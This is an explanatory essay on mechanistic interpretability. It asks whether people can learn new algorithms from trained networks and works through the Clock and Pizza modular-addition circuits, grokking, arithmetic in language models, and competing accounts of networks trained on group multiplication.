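# Can people learn new algorithms and concepts by reverse-engineering trained neural networks?

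## What would count as learning a new algorithm from a network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large collection of numbers set by an automatic training process. Nobody writes down the steps by which it turns an input into an answer. Reverse engineering a network means working out what procedure it follows by studying those numbers and what the network computes with them. The field that does this, mechanistic interpretability, grew out of work on AI safety, which aims to find out whether a system does what its makers intended. Some researchers now also hope to learn from networks, because one that performs a task unusually well may contain a method or an idea that people could use themselves. *Explainable AI* (2026) argues that the representations inside scientific models may reveal new principles if people extract them properly, much as equation-fitting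 software has found empirical laws in data.

Whether people have learned a new algorithm from a network depends partly on what counts as learning one, because researchers can correctly describe how a network works without anyone learning anything new about the task.

### What is inside a trained network

A network is a stack of layers. The input (an image, a sentence, a chess position) becomes a list of numbers, and each layer turns the list z it receives into a new one. In the simplest case, the layer computes f(Wz + b), where W is a grid of numbers, b is another list, and f is a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The entries of W and b are the weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The lists that pass from layer to layer are the activations, which change with the input.

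Current language models are transformers, which keep a separate list of numbers for each position (a word or other item) in the input. Attention layers move information between positions. Each position receives a weighted mixture of the information at other positions, and the network computes the weights anew for every input. In an example from the newsletter post *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, attention moves information from the word "Texas" to a position three places later. The other layers process each position separately.

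Training usually starts from random weights. In an interview with Mounk, the computer scientist David Bau described the process as strengthening the network's connections when it gets an answer right and weakening them when it gets one wrong, billions of times over. This process favors right answers but doesn't prescribe the steps for reaching them. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, points out that an ordinary program does something because a human specifically programmed it to. AI systems, by contrast, are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his colleague Chris Olah.

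The people who train a network know what task it performs but not how, and watching it perform may not tell them. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explain why with a cash register, which they describe at three levels taken from the neuroscientist David Marr. At the level of function, the register adds. At the level of algorithm, it could represent numbers in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and the steps for adding depend on which it uses. In decimal, it adds the least significant digits first and carries when a sum reaches ten. At the level of implementation, either gears or silicon could carry out those steps. A customer who sees only correct totals cannot tell which algorithm or hardware the register uses.

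Reverse engineering starts from the implementation, which in a network is completely open to inspection, and tries to recover the algorithm. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes three working assumptions behind this approach. The first is that activations encode the variables of an internal computation, which researchers call features. The second is that successive layers combine features in structured "circuits", and the third is that these circuits together implement algorithms that people can describe, at least to some degree. The third assumption matters most here, because a network might instead work through many small adjustments that have no description much shorter than the weights themselves, which would leave people no algorithm to learn. The weights alone do not count as such a description. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*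 (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) observes that researchers already have a network's exact computation, and that nobody regards this as understanding it.

### Algorithms and concepts

Researchers extract two kinds of results from networks. One is a recovered algorithm, an explicit procedure in formulas or code that they say the network implements. Anyone can run it without the network and, in some cases, prove that it works.

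A recovered concept is defined more loosely than a recovered algorithm. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and is minimal, meaning that irrelevant information has been removed. They represent it as a vector v, a direction in the space of a layer's activations. Multiplying v and the current activations z entry by entry and adding up the products gives a number, v·z, which should be higher when the concept is present than when it is absent. This method assumes that networks store concepts as directions. Schut and colleagues call this assumption strong, cite a good deal of evidence for it, and accept that they may overlook concepts stored in other ways.

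Someone who has the vector v for a concept can measure how strongly the concept figures in a given chess position without knowing what the concept is. To learn the concept, people still have to study examples and try to grasp what they share. This extra step makes claims about concepts harder to settle than claims about algorithms.

### Knowledge that only machines have

The usual picture of what there is to find in a network comes from Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. In a 2022 conference talk, summarised in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), she described what humans can represent and what machines can represent as two regions that only partly overlap. Schut and colleagues, including Kim, write H for what humans know, including their concepts and the abilities these support, and M for the machine's equivalent. M∩H is the overlap, H−M is what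 only people know, and M−H is machine-only knowledge. The researchers say most interpretability research has looked only in the overlap, by searching networks for concepts that people already have.

A system can beat every human without having anything in M−H. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. If a chess program wins because it examines millions of positions a second, people can learn little from it because they cannot do the same. They can learn only from the other two sources, which Schut and colleagues treat together as superhuman knowledge.

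Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts that appear to belong in the overlap between the two circles would turn out, on careful inspection, to differ between people and machines. Their example is a single unit that OpenAI researchers found in a network and named the "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They warn that the familiar name hides systematic differences from what people mean by sentiment. They also reject the view that the two circles will merge as models grow. They argue that the gap may have seemed to narrow while machines were approaching human ability, but that superhuman machines will probably widen it. That is plausible as a claim about ability, but it does not establish that what lies in the wider gap will divide into parts small enough for a person to understand.

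### Moves, proofs and internals

People can learn from a machine without examining its internals. The standard example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) recounts that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo.

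Go players did learn from such programs. *Computers and chess masters* reviews evidence that the quality of individual decisions in human games was fairly stable until a free engine of the same kind appeared in early 2017. It then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points above the earlier level. Players in the Korean army, who had no access to the engine, did not improve significantly. Yet Hewitt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody understands the general concept behind move 37. So a player can copy a move and win with it while the reason for it remains in M−H.

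Sometimes people also learn the reason behind a machine's moves. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), 1,155 people played a game of ten moves through a network of linked points, where each link was worth between −50 and +400. The best strategy was to accept early losses in order to reach the most valuable links. In 15 populations made up only of humans, one participant in 600 discovered this. Another 15 populations included three machine players in their first generation, and later players learned by watching and copying someone from the generation before, without knowing whether that player was human. In nine of these populations, the strategy survived through every later generation. Between about 30 and 50 per cent of the human players who came after the machines also described it in their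 own words, though nobody had examined the machines' weights. The strategy was simple enough to state in a sentence. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast it with DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures at a superhuman level but has so far given people no new intuitions about folding.

A machine can also write its discovery down. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly distance 1 apart. The best known arrangement, a rescaled square grid, gave n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, and most mathematicians believed that nothing could do much better. The model's proof uses deep results from algebraic number theory to construct arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Mathematicians learned from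 the text as they would from a colleague's paper. They checked it and wrote a companion paper explaining it, and one of them, Will Sawin, refined the argument to show that δ can be 0.014. In the companion paper, Thomas Bloom asked whether the proof had taught anyone something new about the problem, and answered with "a moderated yes".

More such proofs followed in the same year. OpenAI published a set of ten with a document in which the model reconstructs how the proofs were developed (Willison, 2026). That document is also model-written text, which people can read without examining activations. The same is true of code. Hassabis describes how DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches through possible programs, found a new way to multiply matrices, and anyone can read the result.

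Reverse engineering is for finding knowledge that doesn't appear in a system's moves or its writing. It matters most when a network gives excellent answers but no usable explanation. Some researchers have proposed studying powerful systems this way instead of deploying them.

### Four tests for a claimed discovery

A claim to have learned something from inside a network can go wrong in several independent ways, and four questions separate them.

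One question is whether anybody already knew the idea. Answering it can take a long search, because an old idea may appear in unfamiliar notation or come from a distant field. AI-written proofs have the same problem. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, a mathematician named Wood said that she and others had recognised "very similar ideas in the literature that weren't credited". Novelty also comes in degrees. Number theorists already knew the tools in the unit-distance proof well, but it was surprising that those tools were relevant to points in a plane.

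Faithfulness is how closely the account matches the network's internal computation as well as its outputs. The most common mistake is to find a quantity in the activations and assume that the network uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that a network represents from information that its later computations use, and cites language models that encode grammatical properties their task never required. To test whether a network uses a quantity, researchers can change it and see whether the output changes. An effect on the output shows that a component matters, but not what it does. Other parts of the network also sometimes compensate for damage, which can hide a component's role. Hu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to say beforehand which quantities should change, and how, if their account is right.

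What is learned should also be usable outside the network. An algorithm passes this test if it works as code on new inputs. Schut and colleagues test a concept by checking whether it helps a second AI agent solve a task, and then whether it helps a person. The test is harder for claims about nature. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, object that interpretability research is about interpreting "the *model*, not the *world*", because a network can predict well by means that have nothing to do with how its data came about. Hu and colleagues agree that a mechanism found in a model is at first only a source of hypotheses, which need independent evidence. The objection has less force for a method of calculation, because people can check the method with a proof or a benchmark, wherever it came from.

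The remaining question is whether people needed to study the network's internals to learn what they did. Brinkmann's players learned their strategy by watching, and Go players improved with an engine whose weights they never studied. A team that extracts a concept from a network and teaches it successfully still has to show that its students learned more than they would have from the network's moves alone.

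An algorithm recovered from a network can be described correctly and still not be new, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network has learned to multiply whole numbers, and researchers report that it uses the formula ab = [(a + b)² − (a − b)²]/4. For 23 × 17, it would compute the sum, 40, and the difference, 6, then take a quarter of 1600 − 36, which is 391. To test this, the researchers overwrite the activations that encode the difference so that they represent 10. If the report is right, the output should change to (1600 − 100)/4 = 375, and it does. Similar predictions hold for thousands of other pairs, so the report is faithful to the network. The formula also works as code for any two whole numbers, and nobody could have identified it from the outputs alone, since long multiplication gives the same products. The researchers have learned how this network multiplies, but the method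 is not new, because nineteenth-century human calculators used it with printed tables of quarter-squares.

Now suppose instead that the output stays at 391 after the edit, and further edits rule out the possibility that other parts of the network compensated. The activations contain the difference, but the network doesn't use it to produce the answer, so the account is unfaithful. The formula still multiplies correctly, and if it were new to mathematics, people would have gained an algorithm. But the credit would belong to the researchers who guessed it, and the network's own method would still be unknown.

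## How do small networks do modular addition, and was the method new?

Researchers have taken real networks apart in much the same way as the made-up multiplying network above, and they have studied modular addition most closely. Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock. With p = 12, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. If a and b are both between 0 and p − 1, a person adds them and subtracts p if the total is at least p.

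In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to do modular addition with p = 113. It had about 226,000 weights, at a time when language models already had billions. The input was a, b and an equals sign. The network replaced each number with a list of 128 learned values, its embedding. One attention layer gathered information about a and b at the position of the equals sign. A layer of 512 neurons then processed this information, turning negative values into zero. A final grid of weights turned the neurons' outputs into 113 scores, one for each possible answer, and the network's answer was the one with the highest score.

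Only 113 × 113 = 12,769 such questions exist. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. By the end of training, it got nearly all the unseen questions right, so it had to be doing more than recalling stored answers.

### The Clock

The recovered algorithm, which later researchers named the Clock, turns addition into rotation. It spaces the numbers from 0 to p − 1 evenly around a circle, with the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers go around the circle before returning to the start. An ordinary clock face has p = 12 and k = 1.

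The embedding supplies the coordinates of the two points, (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb). The attention layer and the neurons then combine them by the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These are the coordinates of a point at the angle w(a + b). The wrapping takes care of itself, because a full turn leads back to the same place. Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c the score

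cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the correct answer. The network can do this last step with fixed weights, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are the same for every question. Combining the two points is harder, because the network has to multiply quantities that both depend on the input. Attention can help because it computes mixing weights from one number and multiplies them by the information it carries from another.

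With p = 13 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are about 27.7° apart. The number 9 sits at 249° and 8 at 222°. Their sum is 471°, which is one full turn plus 111°, the angle of 4. This is correct, since 9 + 8 = 17 and 17 − 13 = 4. The answer 4 scores 1, its neighbours 3 and 5 score 0.89, and 10 and 11, on the far side of the circle, score −0.97.

A lead of 1 over 0.89 is narrow, and it shrinks as p grows. With p = 113, the neighbours would score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies. If the example also uses k = 5, which puts the numbers around the circle in a different order, the answer 4 scores 2 and no other answer scores more than 0.69. The waves reinforce one another at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere. Few frequencies are needed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja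 and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the frequencies are random, a number proportional to the logarithm of p is enough for a clear lead.

### How Nanda and colleagues checked it

The first clue came from Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. A pattern over 113 numbers can contain 56 frequencies, but only six were appreciably strong in the trained embedding. The later parts of the network used five of those six: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

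If the network uses the Clock, its neurons' outputs should contain cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) for each of the five frequencies, ten quantities in all. Nanda and colleagues found that the final grid of weights relied almost entirely on ten directions in the neurons' activations, one for each quantity. The matching cosine or sine explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation along each direction. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variation in the scores.

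All of this could be true even if the network contained these quantities without using them, so the researchers also removed parts of the computation and measured the effect on the loss, which is higher when predictions are worse. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70 per cent, which suggests that the remainder was mostly noise. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the neurons' outputs, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

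They explained less about the multiplication itself. They could describe the inputs and outputs of the layer of neurons, but not how the neurons computed the outputs from the inputs.

### The Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a network on modular addition with p = 59. They fixed its attention so that every position always received the same weight, which meant the layer could only add the two embeddings. The network still learned the task perfectly, even without the variable attention weights that make multiplication easy.

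It placed the numbers on circles, as in the Clock, but then worked with the point halfway between a and b. School trigonometry gives the coordinates of that midpoint:

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The angle depends on the sum, but it is half of w(a + b), the angle that represents the answer. With p = 13, the pairs 9 + 8 and 1 + 3 both have the answer 4, but their midpoints lie at 235° and 55°, on opposite sides of the centre. Each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which is where the name Pizza comes from.

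Doubling the angle brings the two slices together, since 470° and 110° are the same direction. The network can do this without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t (the two never differ by more than about 0.17). Absolute values are easy for neurons that turn negative numbers into zero: one neuron passes on x when x is positive, another passes on −x when x is negative, and their sum is |x|. The resulting score for the answer c is

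|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle, so the method is weaker when the midpoint is close to the centre. The distance is 0.97 for 9 and 8, but only 0.12 for 0 and 6, which lie almost opposite each other. The score for 0 + 6 still peaks at 6, but its lead over the neighbouring answers is only 0.014, compared with 0.11 for 9 + 8. If two numbers are exactly opposite, the midpoint is the centre and has no direction.

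The remedy is again to use more frequencies. With k = 2, the numbers 0 and 6 are next to each other on the circle and the length is 0.97. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but the strongest circle from their network, it got 32.8 per cent of questions right and failed completely at certain values of a − b. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent. Each of the three also had a companion circle at twice its frequency, which works best for the pairs that the main circle handles badly.

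Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling by running the neurons on every possible input, which establishes that it happens but not how. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out the rest. They noticed that each neuron has an angle φ at which it reads the midpoint, that its effect on the scores follows the angle 2φ, and that the neurons' angles are spread almost evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is then like estimating the area under a curve with many thin rectangles. The area in question is

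∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs. They found the same pattern in 150 further transformers, and used it to put a limit on the layer's error without trying every input.

### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues proposed two measures for deciding which algorithm a network uses. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score changes after a tiny change in the embedding of a with how it changes after the same change in the embedding of b. In the Pizza algorithm only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the two effects are identical and the measure is 100 per cent. In the Clock algorithm the effect of changing a depends on b, and the two effects generally differ. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37 per cent for the network with constant attention and 33.36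 per cent for a comparison network with ordinary attention.

Distance irrelevance is calculated using only the score of the correct answer. In the Pizza algorithm, that score depends on a − b, so it hardly varies among input pairs with the same difference. The measure is the average spread within groups of such pairs divided by the spread over all pairs. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues treat distance irrelevance as decisive when it conflicts with the other measure.

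They then trained many networks between these extremes, blending ordinary and constant attention in different proportions. Networks with little ordinary attention mostly became Pizzas and those with a lot mostly became Clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to become Clocks. They suggest this is because extra width helps the ordinary layers more than it helps attention. Some networks may run a Clock on one circle and a Pizza on another.

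Many networks also fall outside these two algorithms. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles clean enough for the analysis. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, doubt that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They examined the signals entering the neurons and found the Pizza's flat disc in both of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They also trained 703 networks of each type. In both types, neurons tended to respond most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle, supposedly a mark of the Pizza. They conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally,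 and that neither of the older measures always separates the two types. (McCracken and colleagues place both under one scheme related to the Chinese remainder theorem.) Even so, their own comparison shows that gradient symmetricity differs strongly between networks with and without ordinary attention.

The output scores are not enough to tell whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) constructed artificial scores from a pure Pizza and found that the Clock's formula still explained 81 per cent of their variation. Yip and colleagues add that the companion circles make a Pizza's scores look more like a Clock's. The 95 per cent that Nanda and colleagues reported is good evidence that their network ends by adding up cosines of w(a + b − c), but much weaker evidence of how it computes those cosines.

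### Was either method new?

The Clock was not a new method. Ancient astronomers used equivalents of the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, and treating wrap-around arithmetic as rotation is standard mathematics. That familiarity probably helped Nanda and colleagues recognise the formulas in the weights. A follow-up, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), also relies on known mathematics. It extends the Clock to multiplication that wraps around, using a kind of logarithm to turn multiplication into addition, as slide rules do.

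The Pizza, a procedure found in a trained network, has a better claim to being new, though in a modest sense. Zhong and colleagues call it "previously undescribed", and nobody seems to have contradicted them. Its ingredients are elementary, but people had little reason to combine them, because someone who wants to add two numbers can usually use multiplication as well.

Neither method is a useful way to add outside the network, though. Both can run as ordinary code for any p, but with p = 113 and five frequencies, scoring every answer requires computing 565 cosines, whereas ordinary modular addition takes one addition and at most one subtraction. The methods make sense only for a machine that is built from weighted sums and must score every possible answer separately.

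Researchers needed to look inside the networks to work out the algorithms. Clocks and Pizzas both reach 100 per cent accuracy, so their answers are identical. Someone with access to only the scores could have noticed that they varied with a − b, since distance irrelevance is calculated from the scores alone. But researchers found the circles and the midpoint by examining the embeddings and activations.

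### Sudden generalization

People learned more from this case about training than about addition. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues had reported that small networks sometimes learn their training examples perfectly, fail on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly start getting those right too. They called this grokking. Nanda and colleagues' network also did this. It soon memorized the training answers, but its accuracy on unseen questions stayed low until around the 10,000th pass through the training data, with little visible change in between.

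Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues looked for the Clock in saved copies of the network. They measured how well each copy did when they kept only those frequencies in its scores, and how well it did on the training questions when they removed only those. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers without using the five frequencies. From then until pass 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, even for questions whose answers it had already memorised, but its performance on unseen questions hardly changed. That performance jumped in the last phase, up to about pass 14,000, when the memorised answers faded.

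The probable cause is weight decay, a rule that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step of training. The Clock solves the task with smaller weights than a memorised table does, so the shrinking favours it. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks studied did not grok.

This finding did depend on reverse engineering, because testing the network's answers could not have revealed the gradual build-up. It also led to predictions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues treated grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit, and correctly predicted two effects that nobody had reported. One of them, "ungrokking", is a return to memorising when training continues on much less data. However, the measurements require knowing the finished algorithm, so they show only afterwards that a sudden change was coming. Nanda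 and colleagues say they could not have predicted when it would happen.

### How language models add

Language models learn to add from text, without being designed to do so. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with six to eight billion weights add numbers below 100. All three represented a number as a position on a line and a position on each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The line gives the number's rough size, the circle of period 10 gives its last digit, and the circle of period 2 shows whether it is odd or even. The researchers call the combined shape a helix.

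To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model the wrong first number, then overwrote that number's activations with the values the helix formula gives for the right one. In GPT-J, this restored the correct answer's score 86 per cent as well as copying in the real activations did. Attention carried the two helices to the last position, several middle layers built the helix for a + b, and later layers turned that into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark regard this as a form of the Clock. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, the same step that Nanda and colleagues had been unable to explain.

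Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B stores the months in a ring but does not use a twelve-hour Clock to add them. Asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 as ordinary decimal addition, then converts 14 into February. A researcher who inferred a Clock from the ring would therefore be wrong. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from the month question into a plain addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. It often had the right sum even when it named the wrong month. Most of the adding at the decisive layer took place in 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer, and switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent.

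Other researchers deny that large models have an algorithm for arithmetic at all. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) summarises a line of work, including a 2025 paper by Nikankin and colleagues, that finds only rules of thumb tied to particular ranges of numbers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identifies neurons in a version of Llama that track the sum's last digit, its tens digit or its remainder after division by a small number, and notes that Nikankin and colleagues had found the same features. The disagreement may be partly about words, because a few dozen such neurons can look like separate tricks when examined one at a time and like a Fourier method when examined together.

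Adding longer numbers requires carrying. Language models write the answer from left to right, so they need each carry before they have written the digits that produce it. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied the model Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers, and found that it represents the carry as a continuous quantity. For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, which together are worth 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds. Rounding down gives a carry of 1. According to Wen and colleagues, the model's estimate of this quantity is slightly noisy, so when the true value is close to a whole number, the estimate can fall on the wrong side of it and make the digit wrong by one. People adding on paper don't need this estimate because they work from right to left.

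## How can we tell that a recovered algorithm is the network's own?

The Clock, the Pizza and the carry estimate in Qwen3-4B are claims about what happens inside a network. Neither correct answers nor a close match to the network's scores can establish them, so researchers check a recovered algorithm against the network's internal computation, usually by changing that computation. In the simplest method, ablation, they remove part of the computation and measure how much worse the network performs, as Nanda and colleagues did with the Clock's frequencies.

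Intervening on activations tests a more specific claim, such as that a network for adding three numbers stores the sum of the first two in certain activations. A researcher runs the network on 2 + 3 + 4 and on 6 + 1 + 5, then copies those activations from the second run into the first. If the claim is right, the first answer should change from 9 to 7 + 4 = 11. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

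Researchers can also replace part of the network with the proposed formula and check whether the network still works. A formula can pass this test even if it reaches its result by different steps from the part it replaces. If the algorithm works in stages, researchers can compare its intermediate results with the activations after each layer. Such a match is part of the evidence that some simplified transformers run a numerical method called EAGLE.

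Careful researchers can run several of these checks and still disagree, as they did over networks trained on group multiplication.

### Permutations as a test case

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into one. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must change nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. Modular addition is one example. Another consists of the six permutations, or rearrangements, of three objects. If A, B and C are in a row, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. The order of combination therefore matters, unlike in addition.

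Two of the six permutations, doing nothing and swapping the first two objects, leave C in last place. They form a subgroup, because combining them always gives one of the two again. Applying the same extra permutation after each member of a subgroup produces a coset. Here the cosets divide the six permutations into three pairs, according to where C ends up. Applying the extra permutation first instead pairs them by which object ends up last.

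The networks in the dispute were mostly trained to combine permutations of five objects. Given two of the 120 permutations, a and b, a network had to output their combination ab, so there were 14,400 possible inputs. Each network had a single layer of neurons.

### Matrices or cosets?

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the Clock to all groups. For example, if three objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation of them is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2×2 matrix can express. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. Mathematicians call such a translation into matrices a representation, and they call it irreducible if it doesn't break up into smaller ones.

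According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for abc⁻¹. The trace is 2 when c is correct, because abc⁻¹ is then the identity, and 0 or −1 otherwise. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's score. The researchers knew of no earlier description of the general algorithm, though its ingredients are standard mathematics.

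In their main network, two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores. One used 4×4 matrices, and the other recorded only whether a permutation takes an odd or even number of swaps. When they kept only this part of the scores, the loss fell by 70 per cent. The weights that read the input used only 17 independent directions out of a possible 120, matching the 16 entries in a 4×4 matrix plus the single entry in the other representation. They also reported that the activations contained the product matrices and that ablating the parts their account relied on ruined the network's performance.

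Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and came to a different conclusion. In their account, a neuron helps determine, for example, whether C ends up in the first place. Permutation a moves C to some place p, and permutation b then moves the contents of some place q to the front, so C ends up first only if p = q. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers. The number for a is 2, 0 or −2 when p is 1, 2 or 3, and the number for b is −2, 0 or 2 when q is 1, 2 or 3. The sum is zero exactly when p = q. Because the neuron also outputs zero when the sum is negative, a second neuron with the signs reversed gives a positive output in those cases. The answers to nine such questions, one for each object and place, identify the permutation.

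This method needs no matrices, but its scores can be almost the same as the traces. Suppose the network scores each candidate by counting the objects that the candidate and ab put in the same place. The correct answer scores 3, and the wrong ones score 1 or 0. Each score is exactly one more than the corresponding trace, so the two methods rank every answer identically. Stander and colleagues proved a more general link between shared cosets and traces, so the match Chughtai and colleagues found between the network's scores and the traces is evidence for both accounts.

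Their own evidence came from 128 networks trained on five objects and 100 trained on six. They searched every subgroup and found that the inputs to most neurons were nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup. When they removed the neurons without this pattern, 126 of the 128 five-object networks lost no accuracy. Exchanging the weights for a and b reduced accuracy to 1 per cent. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero. Reversing both signs did no harm, as expected under their account, because the two numbers still cancel.

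In another test, Stander and colleagues changed the neurons to output the absolute value of their input, which let one neuron do the work of a mirrored pair. Accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, although the networks had never trained with such neurons. The matrix account does not predict this improvement. The researchers also looked for matrix multiplication in the activations and found it only in the trivial odd-or-even case.

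### A third account, tested with proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described real properties of single neurons without working out how the neurons fit together. They noticed that the matrices permute a small set of vectors. With three objects, these are the three corners of the triangle, and with five objects they can be five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Their recovered algorithm gives a candidate z, for inputs x and y, the score

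−Σ [b·ρ(z)b′] × max(0, b·ρ(x)a − a·ρ(y)b′).

Here ρ(x) is the matrix for x, the sum runs over all pairs of corners b and b′, and a is a fixed vector that every pair shares. Each term corresponds to a neuron. The quantity b·ρ(x)a is a weighted sum of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It also depends only on which corner x moves onto b, so it is constant on cosets.

Since the matrices only move corners onto corners, the sum can run over the moved corners instead, which turns the score into

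−Σ [b·ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′] × max(0, a·(b − b′)).

For the correct answer, the matrix in this formula is the identity. Pairs with b = b′ contribute nothing, and every pair of different corners has a negative product b·b′, so no term lowers the score. A wrong answer moves some corners onto different ones, which makes some products positive and lowers the score.

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned explanations into programs that compute a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. Each program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates how far the correct answer's score is ahead of the others. It then calculates how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than this difference, the real network must answer correctly. A good explanation should give a high minimum in less time than it takes to test the network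 on every question.

Researchers tested 100 networks trained on five objects, all with essentially perfect accuracy. The coset account guaranteed a minimum accuracy of zero every time. The matrix account gave no useful guarantee either, because it leaves the multiplication step unexplained. The researchers' own account guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, taking 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every question. For about half of the networks it guaranteed nothing. Many of these departed from the proposed algorithm, either because the vector a varied between neurons or because some pairs of corners had no neuron.

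The third account also explains why, in the earlier data, networks learned one representation with 4×4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the common one needs at least five vectors, which require 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs at least ten, which require 100.

A guarantee of zero doesn't refute the coset account, since the program may have used overly pessimistic worst-case assumptions. But Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset team's interventions on a network that the coset account could not correctly describe, and the results went in the same direction. The coset team's results were therefore only weak evidence for their account, although different results could have been strong evidence against it.

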